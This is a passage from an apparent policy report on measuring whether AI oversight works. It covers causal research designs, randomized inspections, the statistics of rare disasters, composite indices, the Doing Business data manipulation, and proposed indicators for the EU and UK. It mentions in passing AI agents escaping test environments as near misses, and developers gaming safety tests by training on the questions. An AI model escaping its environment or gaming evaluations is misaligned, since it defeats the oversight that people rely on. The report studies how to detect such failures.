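- the tools, internet access, time and computing power that the model receives
- the number of attempts, and how to count a partial success
- how people check the scoring in each language
- which results every institute must publish, including bad ones

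The institutes would also need to measure how much their results differ when they test the same model. If three institutes tested one reference model and found cheating rates of 10%, 14% and 18%, a gap of five points between models tested in different countries would be weak evidence that the models differ. Institutes could repeat this check with each new test, as laboratories do when they analyse identical samples to compare their results.

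China was not among the network's founders, so joint results could miss the second main group of developers. But many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so any institute can download those models and run the same tests without the developer's permission.

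## Separating the effect of oversight from other causes

Even if the testing institutes agreed on all their methods and found that people in one country used safer AI than people elsewhere, the country's regulator might not be the cause. The country might use little AI, or its companies might be careful for other reasons, such as fear of lawsuits. A rule made in Brussels or Sacramento might also have changed the models its people use.

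The effect of oversight is the difference between two outcomes for the same country in the same period:

Effect of oversight = harm with the regime − harm without it

At any given time, a country either has an oversight regime or doesn't, so researchers can't observe what would have happened otherwise. They have to estimate this missing outcome, called the counterfactual, from other countries, other companies or earlier years.

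The amount of AI a country uses is especially hard to control for, because oversight can change it. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reported that some New York employers avoided automated hiring tools after Local Law 144 took effect, even though the city was not enforcing it. A researcher who studied only the employers that still used the tools, or who divided complaints by the number of users, would miss this response. Evaluators should therefore estimate the effect of oversight on AI use, harm per user and total harm.

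### Comparing changes instead of levels

The simplest improvement on a ranking is to compare how much two countries changed. In this invented example, the figures are incidents per million users:

| | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the new rule | 10 | 14 | +4 |
| Country without it | 8 | 15 | +7 |

The rule seems to have added 4 incidents if we look only at the first country, but to have prevented 1 if we compare the two countries afterwards. If incidents would have risen by 7 in both countries without the rule, it prevented 3 (4 − 7 = −3). Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It depends on incidents changing by the same amount in both countries without the rule, which researchers can partly check by seeing whether the two countries changed by similar amounts in earlier years.

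*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) proposes the method for India's data protection law, whose main provisions start in 2026 and 2027. Indian companies are adopting generative AI in the same years, so the comparison companies must have had the technology but not been subject to the law. The paper also proposes two related designs. One compares companies just above and just below the threshold for stricter duties. The other, a synthetic control, compares India with a weighted average of countries that have no such law, weighted to resemble India before its law.

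Comparing models just above and just below a legal threshold would work badly for the most powerful AI models. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Few models are close to that threshold, and a developer can choose to stay just below it.

### The same rule at different times

Two countries may differ for reasons nobody has thought of. The evidence is stronger when many countries adopt the same rule at different times, because an unrelated event would have to coincide with each adoption to produce the same pattern. *Capital-Market Effects of Securities Regulation* (Christensen, Hail and Leuz, 2016) uses this design to study two EU directives, which each member state must write into its own national law. One dealt with insider trading and market manipulation, and took effect between April 2004 in Lithuania and January 2007 in Bulgaria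 and Romania. The other dealt with company reporting, and took effect between January 2007 and August 2009.

Christensen and colleagues measured liquidity, or how easily and cheaply investors can trade a share. Trading gets cheaper when investors worry less that insiders know more than they do. For each quarter, they compared companies in countries where a directive was in force with those in countries where it was not, allowing for differences such as company size. Across 26 countries, liquidity rose by about 11% after the first directive and 9% after the second.

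Several checks support the view that the directives raised liquidity. Liquidity did not rise significantly in the year before they took effect, and countries did not seem to time their laws to suit their markets. In a 2011 draft, Christensen and colleagues also repeated the analysis 300 times with random start dates for the countries. Only three of these trials produced an effect larger than the first directive's, and none produced one larger than the second's. The second directive took about a year to reach its full effect, probably because regulators had to hire and train staff.

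Liquidity rose by more than 20% in countries that already regulated well and enforced the directives strictly, as measured by maximum fines, legal powers, enforcement actions and growth in the regulator's staff. In countries with weaker prior regulation, the gains were close to zero however strictly they applied the new rules, so the common law widened the differences between countries.

The evidence for this last pattern is weaker than the evidence for the average effect. Start dates varied almost at random, but the quality of a country's regulation did not. Well-regulated countries differ from others in many ways, and Christensen and colleagues say that their comparison cannot identify which of these differences explains the larger gains. They also did not measure the directives' full costs, so they could not say whether the benefits exceeded the costs.

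Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the usual calculation also uses early adopters as a comparison group for late ones. If a rule's effect grows over time, the early adopters are still improving when the late ones start, which makes the rule look less effective than it is. The effects of the securities directives did grow after they started, so the published averages are more likely to be too low than too high. Newer methods avoid this problem by comparing adopters only with countries that have not yet adopted the rule.

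### EU countries under one AI Act

The AI Act offers less variation than those directives because it is a regulation, which applies directly, so its main duties begin on the same day in every member state. Christensen and colleagues had this problem with another financial directive, which 24 countries finished adopting in the same quarter of 2007. They found no significant effect on liquidity, although other researchers had found one, and they could not tell whether the directive had no effect or their method had absorbed it. A study that relied on the start of the high-risk duties in December 2027 would have the same problem.

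National enforcement varies more. Many states were late to designate their authorities, and the GDPR has shown how differently national authorities can enforce one law. Researchers could record the date on which each authority had the legal power and the staff to open a case, then test whether employers or banks in that country changed their conduct afterwards. They would also need to check why some states were late. A delay caused by a slow parliament would be close to random, but if the government was late because it cared little about AI, companies there might have behaved differently anyway.

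This design could measure what national authorities add to the Act, but not the effect of the Act itself, because the Act applies in every member state. It also cannot evaluate the duties on general-purpose models, since the Commission enforces those for the whole EU.

### US states with and without laws

*Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber, 2026) studies laws on AI in elections by comparing American states that have them with states that don't. Between 2019 and 2025, 26 states passed such laws, most of which ban deceptive AI content or require labels on it. The researchers identified 12,977 candidates who ran for office between 2023 and 2025, collected their available campaign websites, emails and posts on X, and used AI detectors to estimate how much of each campaign's material was AI-generated.

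In the first analysis, which controlled for party, funding, office and incumbency, candidates in states with a ban had AI scores about 15% higher than candidates in states without a law. States may have passed bans because campaigns there already used more AI, so this difference does not show that bans encourage AI use.

The second analysis compared candidates before and after their own state's law took effect, and also compared them with candidates elsewhere in the same year. The table gives the estimated change on the study's scale, where a negative number means less AI content.

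| Candidates | Estimated change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All offices | −0.018 | −0.059 to 0.023 |
| Federal | −0.035 | −0.064 to −0.005 |
| State | −0.026 | −0.076 to 0.024 |
| Municipal (144 candidates) | +0.010 | −0.061 to 0.081 |

Only the result for federal candidates is distinguishable from zero. With three separate groups, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will pass that test by luck (1 − 0.95³). Gueorguieva and colleagues say the result is not evidence that the laws changed candidates' behaviour.

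The study's measure was also broader than the laws' restrictions. A campaign that uses AI to write an honest page about school funding raises its score without breaking a law against deception. But the study left out video, where many deepfakes appear. A law could therefore have reduced deceptive content without visibly changing these figures.

States do not adopt AI laws at random either. According to UC Davis' *Trump's Proposed National AI Framework Faces Uphill Battle*, a state is more likely to pass one if its neighbours have, and Democratic and Republican states prefer different kinds of law. A neighbour without a law may soon pass one, and its companies may already be preparing for it. Federal policy could also affect which laws states pass. According to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026), a December 2025 executive order threatened some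 state AI laws but spared areas such as child safety.

Comparing states hardly works for developers of the most powerful models. New York enacted its RAISE Act in December 2025, and Orrick's *AI Law Center* (2026) notes that it requires safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours. The act covers large developers, many of which are already subject to California's SB 53 and so cannot serve as the untreated case for either law.

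### Early estimates for deepfake rules

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) tested whether a measure of deepfake risk changed after 22 laws, platform policies and international agreements. The measure fell by 1.78 standard deviations after TikTok tightened its policy in August 2020. It rose by 0.29 after the EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, which was within the range of chance. That is weak evidence against the Act, because its duty to label deepfakes did not apply until two years later. The TikTok result is also uncertain, because other events in the same months could have caused the drop.

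*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks* (2026) covers the period around the US TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which bans sharing intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them promptly when notified. AI companies and service providers began changing their policies before the bill became law, so a researcher who compared the periods before and after May would count some of the law's effects in the earlier period.

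None of the three studies shows that an AI law reduced harm. They don't show that AI laws fail either, because the laws were new and rarely enforced, and the outcome measures matched the legal duties only loosely.

### Inspecting companies at random

Regulators can create a better comparison by randomly choosing which companies to inspect. Otherwise, inspectors usually visit after an accident or a complaint. Suppose a factory that averages 10 injuries a year has 20 in a bad year, an inspector visits, and the next year there are 10 again. The inspection seems to have halved injuries, but they would probably have fallen anyway. The AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic followed the summer's breaches, so if there are fewer breaches in 2027, it will be similarly unclear whether the questions caused the drop.

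Comparing volunteers with other companies is also misleading. The US workplace safety agency, OSHA, has a voluntary programme whose members have injury rates far below average. The economist David Levine told Congress in June 2012 that firms need a below-average rate to join. If 100 firms adopted the programme's methods and the methods had no effect, some firms would still improve by luck, and only those firms could join. The same caution applies to the companies that signed the EU's Code of Practice, because careful companies may have been more willing to sign.

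California's workplace regulator chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection between 1996 and 2006. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 inspected workplaces with 409 similar ones that the regulator could have chosen. Inspected firms had 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs, and the improvement lasted for at least five years. The researchers found no sign that inspections reduced sales, jobs or firms' chances of survival.

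One study of workplace safety inspections counted injuries from workers' compensation claims instead of the logs that firms keep for the safety agency. Inspectors often tell firms to keep fuller logs, so an inspection can raise recorded injuries even as it makes the workplace safer. Similarly, if AI auditors told companies to record more incidents, the recorded number could rise even as the companies' AI systems became safer.

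The Department of Labor reviewed the study and rated its causal evidence as moderate. The researchers did not have the list from which the regulator drew its inspections, so they had to find matching firms themselves. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the chosen firms they visited. The inspected firms and the matching firms had similar injury trends before the inspections, which makes a large bias less likely.

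The study measured what an inspection adds when a law already exists, not the effect of the law itself or of the possibility of being inspected. That possibility makes uninspected firms safer too, so the 9.4% probably understates the value of having inspectors.

A trial of AI audits could start with a list of employers that use hiring software, inspect a random half, and later test both halves in the same way, for instance by sending matched fictitious applications. If inspections cut the share of employers breaking the rules from 30% to 20%, the trial would need about 290 employers in each half for an 80% chance of detecting the effect. If the share fell only to 27%, the trial would need about 3,500 in each half.

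Regulators can still focus on the riskiest companies by drawing at random from a list of them. Levine, Johnson and Toffel ran a large trial of this kind on OSHA's programme for the most hazardous workplaces, according to *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures.

### What to collect before a rule applies

Each of these designs needs data from before the rule. Christensen and colleagues plotted eight quarters before each directive to show that countries had been following similar trends. The AI Act's duties for stand-alone high-risk systems start in December 2027, so researchers who begin in December 2026 can collect only four quarters of earlier data. Reconstructing that data later is a poor substitute. When Gueorguieva and colleagues searched the Internet Archive for the missing websites and accounts of past candidates,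 they recovered only about a fifth.

For hiring software, an evaluator would need at least the following, every quarter and on unchanged definitions:

- a random sample of employers, including those that do not use AI
- the tool and version each one uses, and how many people it assesses
- selection rates by sex and ethnic group, from raw data
- the results of the same test applications, sent to every employer in the sample
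- the dates on which each national authority gained its powers and its staff, and opened its first case
- the same data from similar employers in countries without the rule

Evaluators should record when a rule was first proposed and when companies first expected it to pass. They should publish their planned comparison before the rule starts. Otherwise they could try several outcomes and groups of countries and report only the combination that showed an effect.

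### When one country's rule changes everyone's model

All the comparisons between countries assume that a rule affects only the country that made it, which is often doubtful in AI. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) explains that California's AI laws apply based on where the user is, so a company in London or Tokyo must follow them when it serves Californians. If the company then changes its model for everyone, users elsewhere benefit too, which economists call a spillover.

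Companies may also keep the same model and change only its documents for each market, which costs little once the model exists. Schwab and colleagues attribute this argument to Christoph, who contrasts AI with privacy. To comply with the GDPR, many companies rebuilt the systems that store data and record consent, and then had no reason to keep weaker ones elsewhere. Christoph makes an exception for the most powerful models, where safety rules may eventually require changes to the model itself if the EU specifies those rules early enough.

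Both possibilities can produce the same estimate. Suppose a model breaks its instructions in 10% of tasks before a rule applies, and would go on doing so without it:

| Company's response | Rate in the country with the rule | Rate in the country without it | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes only its documents | Stays at 10% | Stays at 10% | 0 |
| Changes the model everywhere | Falls to 6% | Falls to 6% | 0 |
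| Changes the model only where the rule applies | Falls to 6% | Stays at 10% | −4 points |

In the second row, the rule made users in both countries safer, but the estimated effect from comparing them is zero. An estimate of zero therefore doesn't show that a rule on developers failed.

Researchers can distinguish the first two rows by running the same tests on the model from both countries before and after the start date, and by keeping copies of the documents offered in each country. They also need a comparison group that the rule does not reach, such as developers that do not sell in the EU. If the models sold in the EU improve everywhere at the start date while the others do not, the rule is a plausible cause. For the securities directives, Christensen and colleagues found no gain in liquidity in late-adopting countries before those countries' own start dates.

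Public model repositories may provide some of this evidence. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) examines references to the Act on Hugging Face in model and dataset descriptions, user discussions, and the log of changes to files. A new paragraph about compliance suggests a change in paperwork, while a dated change to the model's files might show that the developer changed the model itself. But leading American developers don't put their best models on such sites, so regulators would have to ask them for version histories.

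### Disasters too rare to compare

No research design can show whether oversight prevents catastrophes if there are almost none to count. If disasters strike independently at an average rate of r a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is:

Chance of no disaster = e^(−r × T)

If disasters happen at an average rate of r per year, the chance of seeing none in T years falls to 5% when r × T is about 3. So after T years without a disaster, researchers can rule out only rates above 3 ÷ T at 95% confidence. For five years that is 0.6 a year, or a 45% chance of at least one disaster each year. Ruling out a rate above one per decade would take 30 years without a disaster, and ruling out a rate above one per century would take 300.

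Comparing two regimes is harder still. Suppose good oversight halves the rate of disasters from 0.1 to 0.05 a year. The chance of no disasters in five years is 61% without it and 78% with it, so each country will probably report zero. Even one disaster in five years would not settle the comparison, because it is consistent with any rate from about 0.005 to 1.1 a year.

Pooling data from many countries helps less than it seems to. Observing 20 countries for five years gives 100 country-years, which would lower the limit to 0.03 disasters a year per country. But if the countries all use the same few models, one fault could cause a disaster in all of them at once, so they are not 20 independent tests. Even if they were independent, detecting a fall from 0.04 to 0.02 disasters a year per country would take nearly 1,200 country-years under each regime, or about 59 years with 20 countries in each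 group.

Near misses and safety tests produce far more data. A trial could show within a year or two that audits halve the number of times AI agents escape their test environments. Turning that into an effect on disasters requires one more quantity:

Disasters a year = near misses a year × share of near misses that become disasters

If 1 in 1,000 near misses became a disaster, 200 near misses a year would lead to about one disaster every five years. If oversight halved the near misses without changing that share, it would also halve the disasters. But nobody knows the share. By the rule of three, even after 3,000 near misses without a disaster, we could conclude only that it is probably below 1 in 1,000. Oversight could also change the share, for example by making companies better at containing an escaped agent. The risk would then fall while the number of near misses stayed the same.

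The near misses must also have the same causes as the disaster. In 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers. An independent panel led by former US secretary of state James Baker later concluded that BP had mistaken its improving rate of personal injuries for evidence that its refining processes were safe. A drop in falls and cuts was poor evidence about the risk of an explosion. A drop in rude answers from chatbots would be equally poor evidence about the risk that they help someone make biological weapons.

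Regulators can learn more from each near miss by recording how many safeguards failed before one worked. If 200 near misses occurred in each of two years, but the number stopped only by the last safeguard fell from 40 to 10, the total would not show that the near misses closest to disaster had dropped by three quarters.

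## Combining the indicators and preventing manipulation

Measurements of rules, capacity, enforcement, compliance and safety come in different units, such as numbers of duties, staff per company, days and percentages. An evaluator can convert them into a composite score or publish them side by side in a table.

### One score or a table

A single score attracts attention. World Bank staff wrote in 2005 that a single rank created pressure to reform because politicians and journalists could easily understand it. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) found that the World Bank's Doing Business ranking received 65% of online media mentions from 2010 to 2017 among eight similar indices, including Doing Business. When a review panel advised the World Bank to drop the ranking in 2013, managers refused, arguing that the report would lose influence and that somebody else would publish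 a ranking anyway.

A single score hides the judgments behind it. Before adding indicators together, the evaluator has to decide which direction is good for each one and how much each one matters. Alfaro and colleagues give the example of a Doing Business sub-component that covered both whether a plaintiff can have a defendant's movable property seized before trial and whether a court gives a woman's testimony the same weight as a man's. People can disagree about whether the first rule is good, and no data can show how much it should count relative to the second. A count of fines can rise with better enforcement or with worse conduct, so it has no right direction and does not belong in a composite.

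Alfaro and colleagues wanted the World Bank to drop the total score. They accepted that others might build rankings from the data, but expected the bank and its clients to give those rankings less weight. When B-READY replaced the single rank with three separate scores, the Reuters report carried by ThePrint still opened with the top country on each score, so a project can drop its overall ranking and keep some press coverage.

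*The State Of The Art of Existing AI Indexes*, by Puerta Pereira, compares nine indices, seven of which produce an overall score. All seven do so by adding or averaging, which can hide a weak part. A table of the separate indicators suits AI oversight better because readers can see which link between a rule and its effect is weak. But governments and funders often want one number, and anyone who supplies or uses it needs to know how it was calculated.

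### The steps of a composite

The OECD and the European Commission published the standard guide, the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, in 2008. The Commission's *10 Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators and Scoreboards* is a shorter version. Five steps affect the results most.

**Scaling** puts every indicator on the same scale. Doing Business used this formula, in which y is a country's raw figure:

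Score = 100 × (worst − y) ÷ (worst − best)

Suppose an index scores regulators by how quickly they decide cases, giving the fastest 100 and the slowest 0. Three regulators that take 100, 200 and 300 days score 100, 50 and 0. If a fourth that takes 2,000 days joins the index, the first three score 100, 95 and 89, and most of the difference between them disappears. Evaluators can prevent this by fixing the best and worst values in advance. They may also need to stop rewarding speed beyond a certain point, so that a regulator can't earn extra points by closing cases in a week without investigating them. Doing Business set a similar limit for taxes, giving full marks to every total tax rate of 26.1% or less so that countries gained nothing by cutting taxes further.

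**Weighting** determines how much each indicator counts, and equal weights are also a choice. Doing Business averaged 41 sub-components into ten topics and then averaged the topics, so a sub-component counted for more if its topic had fewer of them. In the Global Index on Responsible AI, the same arithmetic gave clean electricity as much weight as AI safety policy. Including two indicators that move together, such as a regulator's staff and its budget, can also count the same strength twice. The Commission's guide lists several ways to choose weights, including one in which experts divide a fixed number of points among the indicators.

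Ignoring **missing data** can reward secrecy. Suppose a country scores 80 for written rules and 80 for capacity, but publishes nothing on compliance. If the evaluator averages the two scores, the country gets 80, so it has a reason to hide a compliance score below 80. Counting the missing score as zero gives 53. Using the average of similar countries, say 50, gives 70, but that is a guess about this country. The safest result to publish is the full range, from 53 if the missing score is 0 to 87 if it is 100.

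The method of averaging can determine how countries rank. The arithmetic mean is the sum of the three scores divided by three, and the geometric mean is the cube root of their product.

| | Written rules | Capacity | Compliance | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country G | 95 | 70 | 20 | 61.7 | 51 | 20 |
| Country H | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

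Country G ranks first under the arithmetic mean, and country H ranks first under the other two methods. Improving a weak score raises the geometric mean more than improving a strong score by the same amount. If country G raised compliance from 20 to 30, its geometric mean would rise by 7.4 points, compared with 2.3 points if it raised capacity from 70 to 80. Either change would add 3.3 points to the arithmetic mean.

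The geometric mean fits a chain of links better, but a single zero makes the whole score zero. Evaluators usually avoid this by setting a minimum score, but the result then depends on the minimum chosen. With scores of 95, 70 and 0, a minimum of 1 gives a geometric mean of 19, and a minimum of 10 gives 41.

An evaluator can test how much the ranking depends on these choices by recalculating the index with many combinations of scales, weights and averaging methods, and can publish the highest and lowest rank that each country reaches. The test should vary every contested choice, including any penalty. In the example, country G has the higher arithmetic mean only when compliance carries less than 36% of the weight.

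### How certain a rank is

Most scores are estimates, so the ranks based on them are uncertain too. Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, developed a way to work out which ranks are consistent with the data:

1. Estimate the difference between one place and each of the others.
2. Calculate a range for each difference, wide enough that all the ranges together are correct at least 95% of the time.
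3. Count the places that are clearly better and those that are clearly worse.
4. The best possible rank is one more than the number of clearly better places. The worst is the total number of places minus the number of clearly worse ones.

One example ranks five American areas by how well children from poorer families do as adults. Trenton comes third. One area is clearly better and one is clearly worse, but the other two are too close to Trenton to tell apart, so Trenton could rank anywhere from second to fourth. The ranges in step 2 have to be wider than usual because making more comparisons raises the chance of finding a false difference.

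Mogstad and colleagues applied the method to the OECD's 2018 PISA tests, which compared the skills of 15-year-olds using samples of at least 5,000 pupils per country. Estonia came first in reading among OECD members, but its true rank could be anywhere from first to fifth. South Korea came fifth and could be anywhere from first to eleventh. Eight countries could be among the top three. The results still help identify which countries are near the top or the bottom.

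Other rankings were less reliable. A national ranking of American areas by social mobility could rarely show whether a given area was relatively good or bad. A trial in the Seattle area had helped poor families move to neighbourhoods ranked in the top third for mobility. Mogstad and colleagues found no statistically clear difference between those neighbourhoods and the rest, so the families may not have gained the better prospects the trial was designed to give them.

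Rankings of countries by AI compliance would often be uncertain. Suppose evaluators test 200 random employers in each of three countries and find compliance rates of 62%, 58% and 54%. The gap between the first and the last is 8 points, with an ordinary margin of error of nearly 10 points either way, so each country could be first, second or third. Evaluators can calculate each country's range of possible ranks from an estimate and a standard error for every country, using the software package described in *csranks* (Morgen and Wilhelm, 2024). These ranges cover only the uncertainty in the estimates, not a poor choice of indicator or weight, so evaluators also need to recalculate the index with other choices.

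### How governments respond to a ranking

By 2015 more than 50 countries had committees that used Doing Business data to plan reforms. Doshi and colleagues found that these countries made an average of 2.7 reforms a year between 2007 and 2014, compared with 1.2 elsewhere. They rose an average of 11 places in the ranking, while the others fell 13. Each reform moved them up by about one place, nearly twice as far as in countries without a committee, which suggests that the committees picked reforms for their effect on the ranking. But governments that set up committees may have been more eager to reform anyway. Doshi and colleagues also did not know when each committee began, so some may have been set up after the reforms.

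Doshi and colleagues tested the effect of publishing ranks by looking for a change in 2006, when the World Bank first ranked every country. The cost of starting a business was about 5% lower than the earlier trend predicted, and the number of steps about 2% lower. The time and minimum capital required did not fall detectably faster than the trend. Doshi and colleagues call the effects modest, and both estimates fall just short of statistical significance at the usual 95% level. Because the ranking began for all countries at once, there were also no unranked countries for comparison.

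They also ran an experiment with 150 American investment professionals. All read the same four economic facts about an unnamed emerging economy. One group also learned that it ranked 30th in Doing Business, another that it ranked 130th, and a third received no rank. On a seven-point scale, people who saw the rank of 130 were about one point less willing to recommend investing than either of the other groups. People who saw the rank of 30 were not detectably more willing than those who saw no rank. The effect is probably smaller outside the experiment, where investors have much more information, but ministers still have some reason to fear a bad rank.

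Governments that fear a bad rank will look for the easiest way to improve it. An AI index should therefore use indicators that a government can raise most easily by supervising AI better. A count of published AI strategies fails this test, because a ministry can write a strategy in a few months without supervising anybody.

### The altered World Bank data

Doing Business also mattered to the World Bank. According to Alfaro and colleagues, the bank had used the data to justify, design or monitor projects worth $15.5 billion in loans, and it sold advice to governments that wanted better scores. In 2021 the bank's board commissioned the law firm WilmerHale to find out why some data had changed. The firm reported its findings in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021).

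China ranked 78th in the 2017 edition of the World Bank's Doing Business report and 85th in the final draft of the 2018 edition. Chinese officials had complained about the ranking, and the bank was negotiating with its member states for more capital. Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, asked the team to recalculate China's score with data from Hong Kong, which would have raised China to 70th. The bank's chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva, rejected this for political reasons. The team then considered using the better score of Beijing or Shanghai, but that rule would also have helped other countries. Its leaders instead looked for answers in China's data that were open to reasonable doubt and could be changed without affecting any other country. They changed three, on starting a business, access to credit and taxes. China's score rose by almost one point, which moved it back to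 78th.

Machen and colleagues concluded that the pressure came from Kim's aides and from Georgieva. They found no evidence that Kim directly ordered improper changes. *World Bank Staff Boosted China and Saudi Arabia Rankings* reports that Georgieva said she disagreed fundamentally with the findings about her role.

The 2020 edition listed the countries that had improved most. Jordan was first in the draft until the team altered Saudi Arabia's data to put that country ahead. The team also changed the data for the United Arab Emirates, which had a similar tax system, but its rank stayed the same. Azerbaijan dropped off the list after the team removed its credit for three reforms. Machen and colleagues attributed these decisions to Simeon Djankov, a founder of the project and co-author of *The Regulation of Entry*. Djankov told them that two regional officials had prompted the Saudi change.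 The officials denied suggesting that Jordan should lose first place. Djankov defended the Azerbaijan decision by saying that the country's government had influenced the local experts.

The World Bank had few written rules for such disputes, so staff could not point to one that a manager was breaking. Many also feared for their jobs. Citing the bank's internal audit of the data controls, *Data Integrity in Production Process of the Doing Business Report Assurance Review*, Alfaro and colleagues report that nine of the project's fifteen staff said they had been pressured to manipulate data, and that eight of them had complied.

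The World Bank paused the next edition of *Doing Business* after staff reported the data irregularities in June 2020. Its board released the investigation on 16 September 2021 (World Bank, *Statement on Release of Investigation into Data Irregularities in Doing Business*, 2021), and the bank closed the project the same day.

### Safeguards

The people who supply the data should be independent of the governments being rated. For 14% of the combinations of country and topic in Doing Business, the data rested on one or two experts. World Bank staff told Alfaro and colleagues that officials in several countries had instructed experts how to answer. Alfaro and colleagues recommended drawing more experts at random from a qualified pool, keeping them all anonymous and leaving out any country where this was impossible. This will be hard to do for AI oversight, because a small country may have only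 a few lawyers who know the subject. Evaluators can rely less on experts by testing products and surveying companies.

Alfaro and colleagues wanted the World Bank to publish every expert's answers without names, along with the code that turns answers into scores. Outsiders could then see when a score had changed without new evidence. The bank has promised detailed public data and replicable results for B-READY. Where only two or three experts answer, publishing each answer could reveal who gave it, so the team should combine those answers before publishing them.

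Alfaro and colleagues proposed a permanent external board that would recalculate the results each year before publication. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular independent audits and keeping draft ranks inside the team. The World Bank president's office saw China's final draft rank nearly three weeks before publication, which left time to look for ways to change it. An AI index could go further by locking its data before anyone calculates a score, then logging every later change with the evidence for it and the name of the person who requested it.

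An organisation that scores AI regulators should not sell them training or consultancy, and it should not take money from the developers whose models it tests. Saudi Arabia bought extensive advice from the World Bank, some of it on matters that the bank's Doing Business index scored. Most of the staff Machen and colleagues interviewed said such contracts created a conflict of interest. Governments fund several AI indices, so a complete ban on public money might leave nobody to do the work. A pooled fund with fixed multi-year grants would make it harder for any one government to punish a bad result.

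### Twelve proposed indicators

Several proposals cover more than written rules. In a 2012 paper for the OECD, the legal scholar Cary Coglianese distinguished between what regulators do, how the companies they regulate behave, and whether the underlying problem gets smaller. Alfaro and colleagues suggested measuring the rule, its application and the result for each Doing Business topic. For AI, the World Internet Conference's 130 yes-or-no questions come closest to this, since some require a record of action.

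Unlike those proposals, the set below measures how many incidents go unreported and pairs each indicator with the most likely way to manipulate it and a check against that manipulation. It also uses rates from random samples where the World Internet Conference records a yes or no. It does not combine the indicators into a total score.

| Link | Indicator | Source, and availability in December 2026 | How to game it | Check |
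|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written rules | 1. Core duties in force: how many of four (assess risks, evaluate models, avoid banned uses, report serious incidents) binding AI law imposes today | Legal texts; available | Pass a duty with wide exemptions | Two coders record who is exempt |
| Written rules | 2. Enforceable duties: how many of the four carry a penalty that a regulator can impose today | Legal texts; available | Create a penalty too small to matter | Publish the maximum as a share of turnover |
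| Capacity | 3. Technical staff per supervised company, in full-time posts | Payroll and company lists; partial | Relabel existing staff as AI specialists | Audit a sample of job records and working hours |
| Capacity | 4. Share of leading new models that a public body tested before release | Testing bodies and release dates; partial | Count brief or restricted tests | Publish the days of access and whether safeguards were off |
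| Enforcement | 5. Share of cases decided within 12 months of opening | Case registers; rarely public | Drop difficult cases | Count dropped cases as undecided and follow appeals |
| Enforcement | 6. Detection rate: share of breaches found by a second team that the first inspectors also found | Repeat inspections; almost none | Warn inspectors which cases will be repeated | Select cases at random afterwards |
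| Compliance | 7. Share of a random sample of covered companies that fulfil a named duty | Field tests; rare | Keep the list of covered companies short | Sample from all companies and ask which tools they use |
| Compliance | 8. Share of company audits that a repeat test confirms | Repeat audits; almost none | Hire a lenient auditor | Assign auditors at random and pay them centrally |
| Safety outcome | 9. Results of safety tests on the models people use, weighted by use | Public tests; no national usage data | Train models on the test questions | Keep questions private and compare with real logs |
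| Safety outcome | 10. Serious harms per million people exposed | Incident, court and hospital records; partial | Report fewer harms | Read it together with indicator 11 |
| Safety outcome | 11. Reporting rate: share of reportable incidents in a sample of company logs that the company reported | Log inspections; none | Delete or shorten logs | Require companies to keep logs for a fixed period |
| Safety outcome | 12. Repeat failures: share of serious failures that recur at the same company within a year | Incident reports with causes; partial | Give each failure a new cause | Have outsiders classify the causes |

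A low value on indicator 10 is a good sign only if indicator 11 is high, or if capture-recapture estimates suggest that few harms went unrecorded. Indicator 9 needs a second column for models developed in the jurisdiction.

### The indicators for the EU and the United Kingdom

The next table applies the indicators to two real jurisdictions, using public information available in early December 2026. "Gap" means no usable public figure exists.

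| Indicator | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Core duties in force | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 in a general AI law; older laws cover some uses |
| 2. Enforceable duties | 4 of 4; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million for general-purpose models | 0 of 4 under a general AI law |
| 3. Technical staff per company | Partial: 36 staff in the unit for the most advanced models; share with technical skills and number of companies unpublished | Partial: more than 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute in 2025, but it supervises no companies |
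| 4. Models tested before release | Gap | Partial: the institute has published tests of several models, but not the share it tested before release |
| 5. Cases decided within 12 months | Too early: the first formal requests date from August 2026 | Gap: no common register of AI cases |
| 6. Detection rate | Gap | Gap |
| 7. Compliance rate | Gap: the test of 50 image generators came before the labelling duty applied | Gap: no general AI duty to test |
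| 8. Audits confirmed | Gap | Gap |
| 9. Safety tests weighted by use | Gap: tests exist, usage shares do not | Gap, for the same reason |
| 10. Serious harms per million exposed | Gap | Gap |
| 11. Reporting rate | Disputed: one or two of OpenAI's three known events | Gap: no general duty to report |
| 12. Repeat failures | Gap: nobody has published a comparison of the causes of OpenAI's three events | Gap |

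Only the first two rows are complete, and both describe written rules, so an average of the available figures would put the EU far ahead because of its legislation. The UK appears stronger in rows 3 and 4, where its institute has more technical staff and has published more test results. A composite would need guesses for 20 of the 24 cells.

Some gaps would be easy to fill. The AI Office could publish its staff numbers by skill, the number of companies subject to each duty and the date of every step in its cases without revealing business secrets. The British institute could publish how much access it gets to models before their release. Filling rows 6, 7, 8 and 11 requires fieldwork, including repeat inspections and access to company logs. A regulator could start with one duty and a few hundred companies, such as employers that use hiring software.
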